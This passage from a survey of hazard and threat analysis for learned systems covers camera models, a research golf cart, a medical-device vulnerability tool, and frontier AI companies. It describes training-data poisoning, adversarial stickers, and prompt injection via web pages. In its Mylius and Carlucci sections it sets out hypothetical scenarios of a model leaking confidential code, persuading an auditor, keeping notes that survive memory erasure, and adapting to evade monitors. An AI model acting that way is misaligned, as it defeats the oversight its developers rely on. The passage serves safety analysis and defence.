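| Assumptions | The training images and labels are honest | Someone may have altered some of them |

Lisova and colleagues' seven interface classes don't fit the additions well. The camera lens was in class 2, for physical tampering, but someone can mislead the camera with a sticker without touching the car. The training images may not be connected to the car, yet altering them can affect every car that receives the model. A team could give the training images their own row and record how many cars use the resulting model.

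In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) show how easily an analysis can leave out the training data. They carried out a HARA and a TARA, the corresponding security analysis, on a camera-based model for self-driving cars. They listed six assets to protect, then set aside three, including the pipeline for training and updating the model, as not directly affected by the weaknesses of learned models. Yet one of their threats is an attacker who uploads altered images into the training data, which is an attack on that pipeline. They recorded this threat under the model's behaviour, where a reader who wanted to protect the pipeline might not look.

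Pavlitska and colleagues rated this poisoning threat as a high risk, along with a sticker that makes a vehicle look like empty road. They considered the poisoning easier because the sticker requires an attacker to be physically close. That ranking is plausible for a company that takes training images from the public, but less so for one that records them with its own test cars. They acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgement and aren't based on incident data.

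Their HARA also lists misclassification caused by crafted inputs as a hazard. By the definition used for the remote car, a crafted input is a cause, and the hazard is a car that doesn't detect what is in front of it. Their table already lists that hazard in another row, where the cause is conditions missing from the training data.

### The TIGARS golf cart

Bloomfield and colleagues included attackers in a HAZOP of a real vehicle with learned components, the research car mentioned earlier. They describe it more fully in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), a collection of notes from the TIGARS project. It was a modified Yamaha golf cart that detected obstacles and adjusted its speed by itself, and it was meant to serve as a taxi on private land.

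The team reviewed the main parts of the design but concentrated on three interfaces that involved learned components, such as object detection and the fusion of data from different sensors. They concluded that security problems could pose credible threats to these components if an attacker could modify their inputs or outputs. One row of the results shows how an accidental and a deliberate cause share an entry:

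| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Deviation | No image from the camera |
| Causes | Hardware failure; tampering with the lens |
| Hazard | Unnecessary safety stops |
| Existing safeguards | Comparison with the lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances; checks before each test |
| Recommended additions | A check that the camera feed is working; a check of image quality |

The two additions are inexpensive and deal with both causes. They would not help against a crafted sticker, because the feed would still be working and the image would be sharp. Comparing with the lidar is more useful, since a printed shirt doesn't change a person's shape. The comparison can't help with a traffic sign, whose meaning is only in the picture. Gupta and Passerone also describe false lidar data that fooled several systems combining both sensors. The TIGARS note on security mentions training data only in a list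 of supply-chain questions for the project to consider.

Bloomfield and colleagues caution that the cart was partly a research vehicle and had not been developed to automotive standards. They would expect a production car to have more protection. They carried out only the HAZOP, which is one step of a seven-step risk assessment. They also tried the 2018 edition of a British code of practice on security and vehicle safety, and thought industry would find it challenging. The revised edition, BSI's *PAS 11281* (2026), also covers weaknesses that look minor in one vehicle but matter more across many connected systems.

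### SAMD and false data in medical devices

Medical devices with learned components raise a different problem, because the manufacturer may not know what the finished system will contain. For example, an app that recommends insulin doses may work with many brands of glucose meter, and the patient connects one at home. If an attacker alters the meter's readings on their way to the app, the model will calculate a wrong dose even though it is working as designed.

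Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *SAMD*, present a tool that looks for such cases during design. It automates the part of STPA-Sec that requires knowledge of attacks. The analyst supplies a control diagram and a description of the device, and the tool then works in three steps:

1. It searches the device's documents for the technologies in use, such as Bluetooth or a particular operating system.
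2. It looks up the ten most recent known vulnerabilities for each technology in a public database, and a language model decides which of them would let someone feed false data to the device.
3. A language model writes an attack scenario for each, in five fixed stages from gathering information to the effect on the patient.

They tried it on five devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. The last column follows from the accuracy they report for each device:

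| Device | What the model does | Vulnerabilities selected | Confirmed by hand | Scenarios accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d-Nav | Recommends insulin doses | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| ABMD | Measures bone density in CT scans | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| IDx-DR v2.3 | Detects diabetic eye disease | 22 | 17 | 13 |
| KIDScore D3 | Assesses embryos | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Oxehealth Vital Signs | Measures pulse and breathing from video | 17 | 8 | 8 |
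| Total | | 57 | 36 | 32 |

The tool found all 30 technologies named in the documents. It retrieved 165 vulnerabilities and selected 57, of which the researchers judged 36 (63%) relevant. Fourteen of the 36 had no patch yet. To see what the tool had missed, the researchers checked 22 of the 108 vulnerabilities it had rejected and found none that were relevant. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because if ten of the 108 had been relevant, a random sample of 22 would still have contained none of them about 9% of the time.

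Hallajiyan and colleagues report that 95.3% of the scenarios were accurate, but this figure is the average of the five devices' percentages, so the single scenario for the embryo software counts as much as the 17 for the eye software. If each scenario counts equally, 32 of 36 were accurate, or 89%. The researchers used two other language models to judge the scenarios, and still recommend a final review by a person.

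The tool's main advantage is speed. For the eye software, it takes about three minutes to do an estimated 5.5 hours of manual work, so a manufacturer could repeat the search every week as new vulnerabilities appear. But the tool covers only false data fed to the system during use, so it would not find poisoned training images. It also starts from published vulnerabilities.

A tool like this can itself be attacked. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to hazard-analysis software built on language models. One hazard it identifies is a tampered system description that steers the analysis. Someone who could edit the device description that SAMD reads might be able to keep a vulnerability off its list.

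### STPA for general-purpose models

Unlike a camera model, which performs one task, a general-purpose language model can write code, search the web and operate other software, and an AI company may use it for its own research. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) analyses such a company. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models. The analysis starts from a published sketch of a safety case, an argument that the company's safeguards would hold even if the model tried to evade them.

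In the example, the model runs experiments and can read and change confidential code. The loss to prevent is the theft of that code rather than an injury. Mylius took 18 hazards from an existing threat model and followed one of them, the model sending confidential data outside the company. The control diagram includes staff, monitoring programs and a human auditor as well as the model. These are four of the unsafe control actions, with a scenario for each:

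| Unsafe control action | How it could come about |
|---|---|
| Staff shut the model down too late after an attempted leak | Managers want the research finished, and security staff lack the authority to insist |
| The command to erase the model's memory between tasks has no effect | The erasing function has a bug, and nothing checks the result |
| The auditor approves malicious work | The model has persuaded the auditor, and nobody gives a second opinion |
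| The model keeps notes in ordinary files, which survive the erasure | The review of file changes misses a pattern of many small ones |

According to Mylius, the analysis made explicit several factors that the safety case should address. Some are purely technical, but others concern authority, deadlines and how easily a person can be swayed. The comparison favours STPA somewhat, because the sketch was not meant to be exhaustive. Mylius also accepts that another systematic method might have found the same factors. As in most of the examples from cars and plants, the analysis found more causes for a hazard that was on the list from the start.

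This analysis considers attackers in its fourth step, as STPA-Sec does. An outsider could hide instructions in a web page that the model reads. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) cites a case on the code-sharing site GitHub in which planted instructions led a model to publish private files. An insider could loosen the monitoring or ask the model to collect code they have no reason to see. The model might also leak the code without an attacker, by mistake or because of an unintended tendency from training.

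So far, "attacker" has meant a person, so the term doesn't cover the model. The analyst still has to decide whether the model's behaviour might change in response to the safeguards, but can do this without deciding whether it has intentions. If its behaviour might change, the team can't assume that the model and the monitor fail independently.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applied three methods to a generic AI company reconstructed from public documents. One of them, FRAM, looks for accidents that arise from ordinary variations in people's work. It assumes that nobody is working against the controls, so it would miss a model that adapts to evade them.

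It did reveal slower problems that can arise without malice. Monitoring programs often check the model's work only after a session ends, when a reviewer may already have accepted the code. When the company installs a new model, the monitors remain tuned to the old one. Another method showed that the public documents identify who may extend a model's use but not who may restrict it. Carlucci and colleagues describe these findings as exploratory, because other analysts could draw the diagrams differently and only the companies know how the work is really done.

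### Can anyone list what such a model might do?

A critic could object that hazard analysis needs a description of what the system does, and nobody can list everything a general-purpose model might do. Doshi and colleagues largely agree, writing that precise safety requirements are difficult to state for general-purpose agents (models that act through other software) because their scope is so wide.

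The same is true of a camera model's inputs, since nobody can list every image it might see. But its dangerous outputs are few. It can miss an object, report one that isn't there, or report a real one wrongly or late, and a HAZOP team can go through those failures in an afternoon. A general-purpose model has open-ended outputs as well as inputs, so the analyst has to look downstream at what the surrounding system lets those outputs do.

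Doshi and colleagues analyse a calendar assistant that can only list appointments, change them and send emails. In their example, a user books a medical appointment that clashes with a meeting. The assistant moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues why, disclosing a private illness with no attacker involved. From this they derive the rule that no email may contain information private to anyone but its recipient. A separate program would check every email before it goes out, so enforcement wouldn't depend on the model following the rule. They tested this approach in a mathematical model of the system. Without such rules, a search quickly found leaks. With them, it found none in any sequence of steps up to a fixed length.

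The reply is convincing where harm has to pass through a few channels that a program can check. In those cases, it doesn't matter whether the model made a mistake or followed an attacker's instructions. But the check needs correct information. If nobody has marked the appointment as private, the email goes out. An attacker who can change the marks can defeat the rule without touching the model, so the system definition should include the marks too.

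The reply is weaker when the harm lies in the text itself, such as wrong medical advice, because a program can't check advice as easily as it can block an email. Each blocked channel also makes the model less useful. Doshi and colleagues accept this loss, and write that in some safety-critical settings such agents may need very limited autonomy or may have no place at all.
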